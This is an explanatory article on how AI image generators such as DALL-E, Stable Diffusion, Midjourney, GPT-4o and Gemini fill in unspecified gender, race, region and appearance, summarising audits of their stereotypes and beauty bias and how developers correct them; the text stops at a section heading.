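# Default depictions of people in AI image generators: stereotypes, corrections and who sets the norm

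## What does an image generator have to fill in for itself?

A text-to-image generator is an AI system that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. DALL-E and ChatGPT Images from OpenAI, Gemini from Google, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion are among the best-known examples. Many prompts describe the people in a picture in only two or three words, and the system fills in the rest. Its default is the gender, age, skin tone and kind of face it tends to produce across many pictures when the prompt doesn't specify them. Since 2022, developers have repeatedly changed these defaults and researchers have measured them, and people still disagree about what they should be.

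The prompt "a photo of a doctor" names only an occupation and a medium. A finished photograph also needs a face with an apparent gender, skin tone and age, a body of some size, hair, an expression, clothes such as scrubs or a white coat, a room in some country, a light source and a camera angle. The generator has to fill in these details because a photograph of the doctor's face can't leave them all open the way a sentence can.

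Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, borrowed the linguistic term "underspecification" for this gap and described the range of details it covers. Prompts rarely say that people wear clothes, but viewers expect them to. "A woman eating breakfast beside her pet" leaves open what counts as breakfast and what counts as a pet, and both vary by culture. An image of "a man counting money in a car" has to show particular banknotes and a steering wheel on one side or the other, and both depend on the country. Camera angle also carries meaning, since film-makers shoot from below to make a character look powerful. English grammar lets a writer mention "a boss addressing workers" without giving the boss a gender. Hutchinson and colleagues argued that in such cases a model will probably fall back on correlations in its training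 data.

### From words to pixels

The software first uses a neural network called a text encoder to turn the prompt into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar embeddings. DALL-E 2, which OpenAI introduced in April 2022, uses an encoder called CLIP that places pictures and captions in the same numerical space.

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes how DALL-E 2 turns a caption into a picture. A component called the prior uses the caption to produce an image embedding, a set of numbers that roughly describes a fitting picture. A decoder then turns the embedding into pixels by diffusion. A diffusion model learns by removing random noise from training pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the embedding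 at each step. The first result is 64 pixels square, and two more diffusion models enlarge it to 1,024. Each picture starts from different noise, so the same caption, such as "a doctor", produces a different person each time.

Some parts of the generator narrow the range of doctors it depicts. Developers use a technique called guidance to strengthen the influence of the text, which, as Ramesh and colleagues note, makes images more realistic but less diverse. The diffusion version of the prior also draws two candidate embeddings and keeps the one that CLIP scores as closer to the caption. As a hypothetical example, if 60% of candidates represented men and CLIP always scored a man as the closer match for "doctor", men would make up 84% of the embeddings kept.

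OpenAI used a different method for GPT-4o. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a single neural network that handles text, sound and images. The network is autoregressive, meaning that it produces its output one piece at a time and predicts each piece from those before it. Shirvani's technical survey, *Image Generation Models* (2026), explains that such a model treats an image as a sequence of pixels or coded patches (image tokens) and estimates a probability for each one given its predecessors. When OpenAI opened the feature to ChatGPT users in March 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasted this autoregressive method with DALL-E's. Because the image model sits inside the chat model, earlier turns of the conversation can also shape the picture. GPT-4o may combine the two methods, as *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), an outside evaluation, inferred that it uses a diffusion component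 to turn its internal representation into the final image.

The systems that recur in the debate are these:

| System | Developer | Date | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | April 2022 | Diffusion model |
| Midjourney | Midjourney | July 2022 (open beta) | Commercial service, revised many times since |
| Stable Diffusion | Stability AI and academic partners | August 2022 | Open-weight: anyone can download, run and alter it |
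| DALL-E 3 | OpenAI | October 2023 | Reached through ChatGPT, which rewrites the prompt |
| Gemini | Google | February 2024 (image generation) | Chat assistant that can produce pictures |
| GPT-4o image generation | OpenAI | March 2025 | Autoregressive, inside the chat model |
| Nano Banana | Google | August 2025 | Nickname of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, later used for its successors |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | OpenAI | April 2026 | Adds a "thinking" mode |
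| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | OpenAI | September 2026 | Two models, Sunburst and Flare |

### Where a default can be set

An image generator's defaults come first from its training data. OpenAI trained DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, and *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) states that generative models are trained to match the distribution of their data, including its biases. Filtering then changes that distribution, sometimes by accident. When OpenAI removed violent and sexual images, it also removed more pictures of women than of men. After the main training, developers tune the model towards outputs that people, or a model that predicts their ratings, score highly. This is called preference tuning, and it is a form of post-training. *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) credits "aggressive post-training" for part of GPT-4o's visual fluency, but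 doesn't say whether OpenAI used raters or, if it did, which faces they preferred.

The remaining places are in the product around the model. Developers can use a system prompt, their standing written instructions, to set how a chat model describes people. Prompt rewriting replaces the user's words before the image model receives them. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), GPT-4 expands vague requests to DALL-E 3 into detailed ones, and OpenAI adjusted the system prompt so that the expanded requests would describe more varied people. Users can also state what they want, or change their personalisation settings if they know these exist.

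Users can easily miss that their prompt has been rewritten. Google Cloud's developer guide *Use prompt rewriter* lists rewriting as on by default for several versions of Google's Imagen model, and Google returns the rewritten text only when the original had fewer than 30 words. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide also says that the main model revises prompts automatically, though developers can read the revised version in a data field. Rewriting steps like these explain why the same model can have different defaults in a chat window and through a programming interface. An open-weight model run at home may have none of these steps.

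### Why a default needs many pictures

Ramesh and colleagues write a generator as P(*x* | *y*), the probability of an image *x* given a caption *y*. A default follows directly from this. For gender it is P(gender | "a photo of a doctor"), which one obtains by adding up the probabilities of all the images in which the doctor appears to be a woman, and likewise for a man. If a language model first rewrites *y* as some other prompt *y′*, the product's distribution becomes an average over the rewrites:

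P(*x* | *y*) = Σ P(*x* | *y′*) · P(*y′* | *y*)

If a prompt rewriter adds "woman" to half of all prompts for a doctor and "man" to the other half, and the image model follows the prompts, half the doctors will be women, whatever the model would have produced without those words.

The prompt matters as much as the feature being measured. If a generator shows only men for "doctor" and only women for "nurse", equal numbers of images from the two prompts will together be half men and half women, even though neither prompt produces any gender variety. Small changes in wording can matter too. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, found that OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced mostly men for "a human being" and mostly women for "someone".

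One picture of one doctor cannot be representative in this sense. If 40% of the doctors in a population are women, a single portrait can show a woman or a man, and either is a fair draw. A hundred independent images generated at that rate will come closer to the population, usually including between 30 and 50 women. Similarly, a user who receives one male doctor has learned almost nothing about the generator, but if the split were even, ten in a row would happen only about once in a thousand tries.

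Sample size therefore limits what a test can show. Balestri generated 400 images per prompt from each model, enough to estimate a share to within about five percentage points. For GPT-4o, OpenAI generated 20 images per prompt and counted the prompts that gave more than one gender, race or skin tone. This test is lenient, because a generator that produces women only 5% of the time would still pass on gender for nearly two prompts in three. OpenAI also used a stricter measure, Shannon entropy, scaled so that 0 means every image falls in one category and 1 means an even split.

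Users often see a single picture. Hutchinson and colleagues proposed two ways to handle ambiguous prompts. Under "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", the image stays as vague as the text, as with a stick figure or a doctor who faces away from the camera. Under "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", the system returns a set of images that spans the possible readings, so that "a boss" produces pictures of many different people. They thought the second approach was more workable, since a picture often can't be vague, but they left open how to measure diversity and which possibilities to include. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) says that the consumer product's thinking mode can now generate several images from one prompt, although OpenAI presents this as an added capability and not as an answer to the problem of representation.

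### Three kinds of prompt

An image generator should vary the people it depicts only in features the prompt leaves open. "A photo of a Black woman doctor in her sixties" is explicitly specified, so returning a young white man is a mistake. "The American founding fathers" names no demographic feature, but it is implicitly fixed because it refers to particular historical people. "A doctor" neither states nor implies a gender, so it is underspecified for gender. Most prompts fix some features and leave others open. "A woman doctor", for example, fixes gender but not age.

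Developers base their corrections on whether a prompt states, implies or leaves open a person's attributes. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that applies when a prompt describes a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". For DALL-E 3, the company rewrote only prompts it called "ungrounded". In its tests of GPT-4o, more demographic variety counts as better for "a doctor", but the right amount for the founding fathers is zero. When users state attributes, OpenAI expects the model to comply even if the result is historically inaccurate.

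An image generator can misjudge whether a prompt leaves a person's appearance open. It may draw every doctor alike when the prompt allows variety, or vary people's appearance when the prompt doesn't and so depict historical people inaccurately, as Gemini did in February 2024. Early versions of DALL-E 3 sometimes rewrote prompts in ways that added people to scenes that had none, or gave human attributes to things that were not human.

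The boundary between what a prompt specifies and what it leaves open is also blurry. "A doctor in Lagos" does not specify a skin tone, but it makes some mixtures of skin tones across a set of images far more plausible than others. OpenAI counts "a stereotypical Indian person" among its well-specified prompts and expects uniform results. That seems reasonable given the word "stereotypical", but much less so given how widely Indians vary in appearance.

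### Norms, unmarked people and harm

When a generator fills a gap, the result often matches a norm of appearance, a shared expectation about how people in a role or group look. A descriptive norm concerns how they do look. For example, many people picture a surgeon as a man, but this is a belief rather than a statistic, and it may be wrong. A prescriptive norm concerns how people ought to look, for instance that a receptionist should be slim and well groomed. The DALL-E 3 system card reports that the model by default produced people who fit conventional ideals of beauty, which is close to a prescriptive norm. A picture alone does not show which kind of norm lies behind it. A smooth-skinned young doctor might reflect a belief about doctors, a taste in faces, or just the photographs that stock agencies sell.

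Linguists have a related idea, markedness, in which the unmarked member of a pair is the one that needs no adjective. English speakers say "woman doctor" and "male nurse" when they think the noun alone would mislead. Research by Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan, summarised by Balestri, found the same asymmetry in CLIP, the encoder behind DALL-E 2. CLIP was more likely to match white and male faces with the plain label "person" and other faces with labels that named race or gender. Users of an image generator get the unmarked kind of person by default and have to add words to get anyone else.

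That asymmetry is one source of what researchers call representational harm, which is harm done by the way a group is depicted, or by its absence, rather than by the denial of a job, a loan or a service. Hutchinson and colleagues expected underspecified prompts to increase the risk, especially for groups that have long been stereotyped. They also gave an example of why an image should be inspected together with its prompt. A portrait of a Black woman is inoffensive, and so is the phrase "an angry person", but a system that answers the phrase with the portrait can reproduce the stereotype of the angry Black woman.

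## Who appears when the prompt does not say?

Researchers audit an image generator's defaults by giving it the same underspecified prompt many times and counting who appears. Most audits since 2022 have found that generators favour light-skinned people unless the prompt names another group or country. Findings on gender are less uniform. One system produces almost only women for "a person" while another produces mostly men, and researchers who test the same system sometimes disagree.

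### The first audits

Auditors compare the people in the images with a reference distribution, which in the early audits was usually the US workforce. If the images are more skewed than the reference, auditors call this amplification.

For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images for each of ten occupations, prompting it for "a photo of the face of" a worker in that occupation. They classed 99% of the software developers as white, compared with 56% in the US workforce. They classed all of the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants as women. Prestige also seemed to matter. White people make up a larger share of American cooks than of American chefs, but Stable Diffusion produced mostly non-white cooks and mostly white chefs.

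For Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), reporters used Stable Diffusion to make 300 images for each of 14 jobs and three crime-related terms, 5,100 in all. Men outnumbered women almost three to one. Women made up about 3% of the judges in the images, compared with 34% of judges in the United States. For some jobs, skin tones roughly matched the American workforce. More than 80% of the CEOs and lawyers had lighter skin, and more than 80% of Americans in those jobs are white. The mismatch was much larger in low-paid work. About 70% of the fast-food workers in the images had darker skin, although 70% of American fast-food workers are white.

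*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 96,000 images from DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. It found that the images followed US labour statistics to some extent, but that all three systems under-represented marginalised groups. Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) added Midjourney and compared the generated images with Google image results as well as workforce data. They found larger skews against women and Black people in the generated images than in either the workforce or the search results.

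An early audit, *DALL-Eval* (2022), found instead that skin tone hardly changed from one profession to the next. Jaemin Cho, Abhay Zala and Mohit Bansal tested Stable Diffusion and two other open models, minDALL-E and Karlo. All three produced more men than women overall, but they differed on particular jobs. For example, minDALL-E made most singers men, while the other two made most of them women.

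### Labelling people who don't exist

These percentages depend on a person or program classifying each face. Luccioni and colleagues point out that the people in generated images have no inherent gender or ethnicity. An auditor can record only how a face looks, so careful audits report perceived gender and perceived race.

Many auditors use DeepFace, an open-source program that labels each face "man" or "woman" and assigns it to one of six racial groups. Its developers trained it mainly on real photographs, so it may be less accurate on generated images. It also has no label for nonbinary people, and adding one would not help much, because nobody can tell a person's gender identity from their face. Bloomberg's reporters labelled the gender of all 5,100 people by eye because such programs often mistake women of colour for men.

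Bianchi and colleagues classified generated faces by race and gender using CLIP, an encoder that links pictures and captions. They took real photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender, averaged the CLIP embeddings for each group, and assigned each generated face to the group with the nearest average. Stable Diffusion also relies on CLIP, so this method shows how the generator's own encoder groups the faces, which may differ from how a person would.

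Cho, Zala and Bansal, in *Supplementary Materials for DALL-EVAL*, checked their gender labels against a human expert's. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, agreed with the expert on 99.2% of generated images, but its accuracy on a standard collection of face photographs was 82%, and CLIP's was 66%. The expert skipped generated faces whose gender was unclear, which probably explains some of the difference. Generated people may also be easier to classify by gender because they look more conventionally masculine or feminine than real people.

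The colour of a face in a picture depends on the light as well as on skin tone, so Balestri first corrected each image using the brightest parts of the background as an estimate of white. A second program located the face and masked out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. Balestri then grouped the remaining skin pixels by colour, averaged the largest groups and looked for the closest match on three published scales. The best known are the Monk scale, which has ten tones from light to dark, and the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types. Dermatologists originally used Fitzpatrick types to describe how their patients, who were mostly white, reacted to the sun, and the scale covers darker skin poorly.

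In an uncorrected image, a change of lighting, camera or background can shift a face's estimated skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. Corrections make the estimate more stable, but make-up and patches of redness can still affect it. Cho and colleagues trained two people to use the scale and found that the software came closest to their judgements when it allowed for lighting. Even an accurate skin tone doesn't establish a person's race. Bloomberg compared how often generated fast-food workers had darker skin with the share of real workers who are white, though its reporters acknowledged that skin tone and race are different things.

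### "A person"

Occupations carry their own stereotypes, so some researchers have used prompts that mention only a person. In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "a front-facing photo of a person" and 135 variations that named a gender, a continent or one of 27 countries. They generated 50 images for each prompt and used CLIP to measure how similar the sets were, from 0 (little similarity) to 1 (a perfect match).

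The images of "a person" were most similar to images of "a man" (similarity score 0.64), followed by "a woman" (0.59) and "a person of nonbinary gender" (0.41). They were much closer to images of people from Europe (0.71) and North America (0.68) than to images of people from Africa or Asia (about 0.4). Ghosh and Caliskan concluded that the model's default person was a light-skinned Western man.

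Ghosh and Caliskan's evidence is stronger for "light-skinned" and "Western" than for "man". The score for women was only slightly lower than the 0.64 for men, and these scores measure similarity, not the percentage of images that showed men or women. CLIP also has its own biases. Ghosh and Caliskan acknowledge this, but report that they reached similar judgements when they compared the images by eye.

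Counts of people are easier to interpret than similarity scores. Balestri generated 3,200 images from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using four prompts that most people would treat as interchangeable. Each ended with the word "photorealistic". DeepFace classed the following shares as women:

| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
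| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

Pooling the two systems gives 61.5% women, a figure that describes neither of them.

The two models' results on race were nearly identical. DeepFace labelled 95.9% of Gemini's people and 96.9% of GPT Image's as white. It labelled 38 of GPT Image's people Black, and none of Gemini's 1,600. More than 60% of the world's population lives in Asia, but DeepFace labelled six of GPT Image's people Asian, none of Gemini's, and no faces in either set Indian.

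The label "white" covers some variation in skin tone. Gemini's faces averaged between 4.2 and 5.1 on the Monk scale, depending on the prompt, while GPT Image's stayed around 3.5. Nearly 90% of GPT Image's faces fell into the two lightest Fitzpatrick types. Make-up may account for part of the difference between the models, because Gemini produced mostly women and often gave them blush, which the software measures as darker or warmer skin.

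Balestri tested the versions available on 28 January 2026, so the figures show how these systems behaved early in the year.

### Jobs

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, asked whether newer models stereotype occupations less. They tested four generations of Stable Diffusion on ten historically male and ten historically female jobs, with five phrasings of each prompt and 20 images per phrasing. DeepFace classed 76.4% of the 8,000 people as men. If the images for each job had matched the US workforce, almost exactly half of all the images would have shown men.

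The share of men rose from 77.0% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 77.3% in version 2.1 and 81.0% in SDXL, then fell to 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which Stability AI released in 2024. That model showed a majority of women in seven of the ten historically female jobs, compared with two to four in the earlier versions. But 98% of the pilots it depicted were men, up from between 80% and 88%. On average, its jobs were 29.1 percentage points from an even gender split, about the same as version 1.5's 28.9 points. The share of people whom DeepFace labelled white rose slightly over the four generations, from 56.7% to 62.0%.

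Scientists are among the clearest cases of amplification. Women hold 48% of US jobs in the life, physical and social sciences but made up only 1% to 18% of the generated scientists, depending on the model. The comparison is imperfect because the official category combines mostly female fields such as psychology with mostly male ones such as physics. Even so, no model came close to the share of women among physicists and psychologists combined.

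Some of the other results seem to include too few women. Gupta and Brown found that only 22% of social workers in version 1.5 were women, but Bloomberg's reporters, who labelled Stable Diffusion's images by eye, found that darker-skinned women alone made up most of the social workers. Bianchi and colleagues classed every nurse as a woman, whereas women made up between 58% and 65% of nurses in Gupta and Brown's four models. Prompt wording could explain part of the difference, because Gupta and Brown averaged five phrasings and Bianchi and colleagues asked only for a face. But DeepFace may also have mistaken some women for men. Such programs misclassify darker-skinned women most often, and social workers had the lowest share of white faces in Gupta and Brown's data.

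One of the two researchers checked 50 images by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48. The sample is small, but DeepFace would have had to mislabel more than half of the women to turn an even split into the overall result of 76.4% men. An error that large seems unlikely, though a smaller one could still change the result for a single job.

Other recent audits give a less uniformly male picture. *BiasIG* (2026) compared eight open models and found that all except Stable Diffusion 1.5 were fairly balanced on sex but poor on racial diversity. One of the fairly balanced models was SDXL, which Gupta and Brown ranked as the most skewed of the four they tested. The two teams used different scoring methods, and it isn't clear which result better describes what an ordinary SDXL user would see.

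Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Blindspots*, tested five newer open models on 12 occupations and found gender stereotypes. Athletes, CEOs, police officers and presidents were mostly men, while nurses, librarians, hairdressers and fashion models were mostly women. Only teachers were split almost evenly. Light skin dominated in most of the occupations. Each model produced ten images per occupation, which is enough to detect large skews but not small ones.

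### OpenAI's own figures

Developers rarely publish demographic counts for their image generators. OpenAI did so in March 2025, when it compared GPT-4o with DALL-E 3 on underspecified prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor". These are its results for prompts that asked for one person:

| | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
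| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts with more than one gender in 20 images | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts with more than one race in 20 images | 52% | 85% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o produced a wider range of people on most measures, but OpenAI said it still favoured men and lighter skin. The main racial change was an increase in Black people, while East Asian people became rarer. Neither model produced a measurable share of people in the darkest of the four skin-tone categories.

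The gender entropy is more revealing than the overall count. It runs from 0 (one gender only) to 1 (an even split). If *p* is the share of men, then:

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

For 79% men and 21% women, this gives 0.27 + 0.47, or about 0.74. OpenAI reported 0.27, so it can't have calculated that figure from all the images together.

OpenAI doesn't explain exactly how it combined the prompts, but it says it computed the shares for "a set of images generated against the same prompt", so it probably calculated the entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results. Pooling the images from all the prompts first can give a very different result. For example, a generator that draws only male doctors and only female nurses, in equal numbers, has a pooled entropy of 1 but an average entropy of 0.

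OpenAI's other figures fit this reading. 46% of prompts produced more than one gender, so the other 54% produced 20 men or 20 women and had an entropy of 0. For the overall average to be 0.27, the mixed prompts must have averaged about 0.59, which is roughly the entropy of 17 men and three women. So a typical GPT-4o prompt for one person returned either a single gender every time or a large majority of one. If OpenAI did average in this way, the wording of the prompt accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation in gender.

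Prompts for groups, such as "three construction workers", gave quite different results. GPT-4o's groups were 56% male, with an entropy of 0.95, close to the 0.99 calculated from the pooled share. Every group prompt produced both men and women across its 20 images. This is partly because group pictures contain more people, but the high entropy suggests that GPT-4o also mixed genders more when drawing several people.

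### How can both 67% and 96% be right?

OpenAI reported that 67% of the people in GPT-4o's images were white. Ten months later, Balestri found that 96.9% of the people in GPT Image 1.5's images were white. The two tests differ in at least four ways, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's models had become less diverse.

OpenAI's prompts included occupations and moods, while Balestri's used only general words for a human being. Naming a job in the prompt can change who a generator usually depicts. In Gupta and Brown's data, engineers, programmers and scientists were more often Asian than people in other roles. Gupta and Brown also used DeepFace, which labelled only 59.1% of their people white, so the program does not always produce figures above 96%.

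OpenAI and Balestri also tested different models, and probably sent prompts to them in different ways. OpenAI mentions that some prompts in its DALL-E 3 tests never triggered the image tool, which implies that a chat model read the prompts first and could rewrite them. Balestri sent prompts to the image models through programming interfaces.

Spennemann (2025), in *Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations*, shows how prompt writing and image generation can interact. He studied 430 images of museum curators and of women in creative jobs, made when ChatGPT still wrote prompts for DALL-E 3. DALL-E 3 got 15.6% of the 710 attributes in those prompts wrong, including about a third of those about age or hair. Spennemann had earlier found that DALL-E 3 added its own demographic biases whenever ChatGPT's prompt left a feature open, so an audit of such a product measures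 the combined effect of both models.

Finally, two labelling programs can classify the same face differently. OpenAI and DeepFace use similar racial categories, but one system might label a light-skinned face with dark hair as white and the other as Latino or Middle Eastern. Nobody can tell from the published figures how much each of these differences contributed. To find out, a researcher would need to send the same prompts through ChatGPT and the programming interface at the same time, then label all the images with the same program.

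### Too many women or too few?

Two people can accept the same count and still disagree about whether it shows a bias against women or in their favour. Gupta and Brown ran a small test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1, in which 13 of 20 nurses, or 65%, were women. In the United States, 87% of registered nurses are women. The model's share is too low if it should match the workforce, and too high if it should show equal numbers of women and men.

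With only twenty images, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way, so the true share could be 50%. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also produced 65% women, but Gupta and Brown had 100 images of nurses from it, which reduces the margin to about nine points. That model's share is therefore clearly below the workforce figure and above an even split, assuming that DeepFace labelled the faces correctly.

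The results are reversed for firefighters. Women were 30% of the firefighters GPT-image-1 generated but are 8% of American firefighters, so the model produced too many women by the workforce standard and too few by the equal-shares standard. If a developer moved both jobs closer to an even split, the pictures would be less stereotyped by the equal-shares standard but less accurate by the workforce standard.

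The workforce standard also depends on how one defines the job. Gupta and Brown compared "cleaner" with a workforce that is 46% female, an average of janitors and building cleaners (29%) and maids and housekeepers (89%). In GPT-image-1's images, 35% of cleaners were women, which is more than among janitors but far less than among maids, and "cleaner" in the prompt could mean either. The workforce figures are also American, though people use the models everywhere.

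Gupta and Brown's 20 jobs together are about half female in the US workforce, so their main result, 76.4% men overall, is too high whether the standard is an equal split or the actual workforce. The choice of standard matters most for jobs already dominated by one gender, and deciding which one a generator should follow requires a value judgement as well as better data.

### When the prompt names no country

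Image generators also default to a particular region when the prompt doesn't name one. Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for everyday objects with and without a continent in the prompt. When they named no continent, 99% of front doors, 96% of kitchens and every backyard looked more like the North American versions than like the Asian or African ones.

Oh and colleagues found a similar default in newer models, including Qwen-Image from the Chinese company Alibaba. They generated images of houses, food, clothes, weddings, doctors and other subjects, either set in one of six countries or with no country named. For each model, they grouped similar images into clusters and compared how each country's images were spread across them. Images with no country named were closest to the American ones, with a similarity of 0.892 out of 1, about the same as between Chinese and Korean images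 (0.888). Kenyan and Nigerian images scored 0.864. The margins of error for these three pairs overlap, so their order means little. American images and those with no country named also looked more modern than traditional in all five models.

Naming a country often replaces the American default with a stereotype. Oh and colleagues found Kenyan scenes full of wildlife, safari imagery in Nigeria, and Chinese subjects with Japanese features. In Ghosh and Caliskan's earlier test of Stable Diffusion, "a person from Oceania" looked like an Australian or a New Zealander and very little like a person from Papua New Guinea. People from the United States and Britain varied visibly between images, while those from Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Bangladesh and Ethiopia looked almost the same each time.

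Nationality affected how sexualised the images of women were. Ghosh and Caliskan used a program that scores images for sexual content, and women from Venezuela averaged 0.77 on its "sexy" scale, compared with 0.16 for women from the United Kingdom. Stable Diffusion's safety filter had already blacked out 17 of the 150 images of women from Colombia, Venezuela and Peru, so those countries' scores would probably have been higher without it.

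Correcting such images by editing them may not work well. Oh and colleagues gave image-editing models five successive instructions to make a picture represent one of six countries, and asked 17 people with inside knowledge of those countries to rate the results. The ratings fell sharply for most models, even though a standard automatic score for how well an image matches its prompt stayed level or rose slightly. When asked to change a picture to an African or Asian country, the models often altered the colours and props but left the person's skin tone and features unchanged. The models also tended to turn non-American scenes into drawings or paintings, while American ones stayed photographic.

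The study treats each country as a single culture, a weakness its researchers acknowledge. China has many recognised minority groups, and no single image could represent all Nigerians or all Americans. The study also had two or three raters per country, too few to show how much people from the same country would disagree about what looks right.

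## How do generated people look compared with real ones?

Generated faces tend to be younger and more attractive than real ones, the bodies are mostly slim, and the women smile more than the men. These patterns can remain even after a developer balances the gender and race of generated people. Counting people by gender and race doesn't detect these patterns, so researchers compare the images with photographs, ask people to rate them, or record each person's expression, pose and body.

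In the DALL-E 3 system card, OpenAI warned that the model defaults to "stereotypical and conventional ideals of beauty", which could make viewers dissatisfied with their own bodies. The card's section on body image doesn't describe a countermeasure like the prompt rewriting for gender and race.

### Faces that outscore photographs

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) audited 27 systems released between 2022 and 2026. The team asked each system for images of people facing the camera, such as a Nigerian female pharmacist. The prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic or national terms with two sexes and eight occupations, though some left out one of the three. None mentioned looks. The team then compared the 51,300 generated faces with 89,435 photographs of real people from six research collections.

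Three programs scored every face for attractiveness. Two were trained on people's ratings of photographs. One of these used SCUT, a collection of Asian and white faces rated by observers in China, and the other used MEBeauty, a multi-ethnic collection. The third program, SwinFace, was trained on celebrity photographs labelled as attractive or not, and the team used it only as an extra check.

The team expressed the difference between generated and photographed faces in standard deviations:

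*d* = (average generated score − average photographed score) / standard deviation

Averaged over the 27 systems, *d* was 1.23 with the SCUT program, 0.94 with MEBeauty and 0.43 with SwinFace. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1.23 puts the average generated face above about 89% of the photographed ones. On both main programs, faces from 24 of the 27 systems scored significantly higher than the photographs.

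The team then asked 550 adults to rate 1,374 of the images from 1 to 7. Raters saw only an oval around each face, so hair, clothes and background could not affect the rating. Photographs averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with at least ten rated images averaged higher, by between 0.34 points (Stable Diffusion 3) and 2.06 points (OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5). Raters preferred generated faces for both men and women and in each of six broad racial and ethnic groups. Sexual attraction doesn't seem to explain the preference, because women attracted to men still rated generated women 1.37 points above photographed women. The ratings reflect American taste, since every rater lived in the United States.

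Professional fashion models scored higher than generated faces on average, but 23% of the generated faces outscored the median model, as did 37% of those from prompts for a woman. The two main programs produced these scores, because no people rated the models' photographs.

### Are newer systems more realistic?

The programs and the human raters disagree about whether the gap is closing. This table shows how far generated faces exceeded photographs in both tests:

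| System | Year | Programs (average *d*) | Human raters (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 2023 | +0.88 | +0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 2025 | +0.77 | +1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 2026 | +0.36 | +1.62 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 2025 | +1.15 | +2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 2026 | +0.65 | +1.81 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2025 | −0.52 | +0.37 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 2026 | −0.01 | +0.62 |

According to the programs, Midjourney's advantage over photographs fell by more than half in three versions, but human raters saw it grow. The raters saw little change between OpenAI's two models, although the programs recorded a large drop.

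Alvero and colleagues suggest that the programs, which were trained on photographs of real people, may fail to capture whatever makes recent synthetic faces appealing, but they did not test this. The programs are imperfect substitutes for human raters in any case. Their scores correlated with the human ratings at between 0.48 and 0.61, so they account for about 23% to 37% of the variation in those ratings. The SCUT program's correlation fell just short of the 0.50 minimum that the team had set in advance.

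The human ratings are therefore better evidence of how attractive people find these faces, though they cover only 20 to 59 images for each system in the table. They don't show Midjourney or OpenAI moving towards ordinary faces. Google's Nano Banana Pro comes much closer to photographs, so a recent, capable system can produce less idealised faces than those two do.

### Which groups score lowest?

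The generators make some groups look more attractive than others. Averaged over all systems and programs, faces from prompts for a white person scored highest. The SCUT program ranked white faces first and MEBeauty ranked Korean faces first, but all three programs ranked Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces lowest, with Nigerian faces last. White faces scored significantly higher than Nigerian faces on both main programs in all 27 systems.

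Naming a country often lowered the score further. Mexican faces scored below Hispanic or Latino ones, Indian faces below South Asian ones, and Nigerian faces below Black ones. But Korean faces scored above East Asian ones on both main programs.

Since people's tastes shaped the programs, the ranking might only show that the programs favour white faces. The team checked this in two ways. They first ran the programs on photographs of real people and found much smaller gaps between white and Black faces:

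| Program | Gap in photographs | Gap in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| SCUT | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| MEBeauty | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| SwinFace | 0.03 | 0.17 |

They then compared each group's generated faces with photographs of the same group. If a program adds a fixed bonus *b* to every white face, the bonus cancels out:

(generated white score + *b*) − (photographed white score + *b*) = generated white score − photographed white score

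Generated white faces still outscored photographs of white people by more than generated Black faces outscored photographs of Black people. The difference between the two gaps was 0.73 standard deviations with SCUT, 0.69 with MEBeauty and about 0.45 with SwinFace.

These checks rule out a constant bias toward white faces, but the same smooth skin or make-up could still raise a program's score more on a white face than on a Black one. The team acknowledges that this kind of bias would not cancel out. Skin lightness itself explains little of the gap between white and Black faces. After the team adjusted for lightness, apparent age, facial fat, blur and 38 other features, 77% of the SCUT gap and 99% of the MEBeauty gap remained.

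### Good character, good looks

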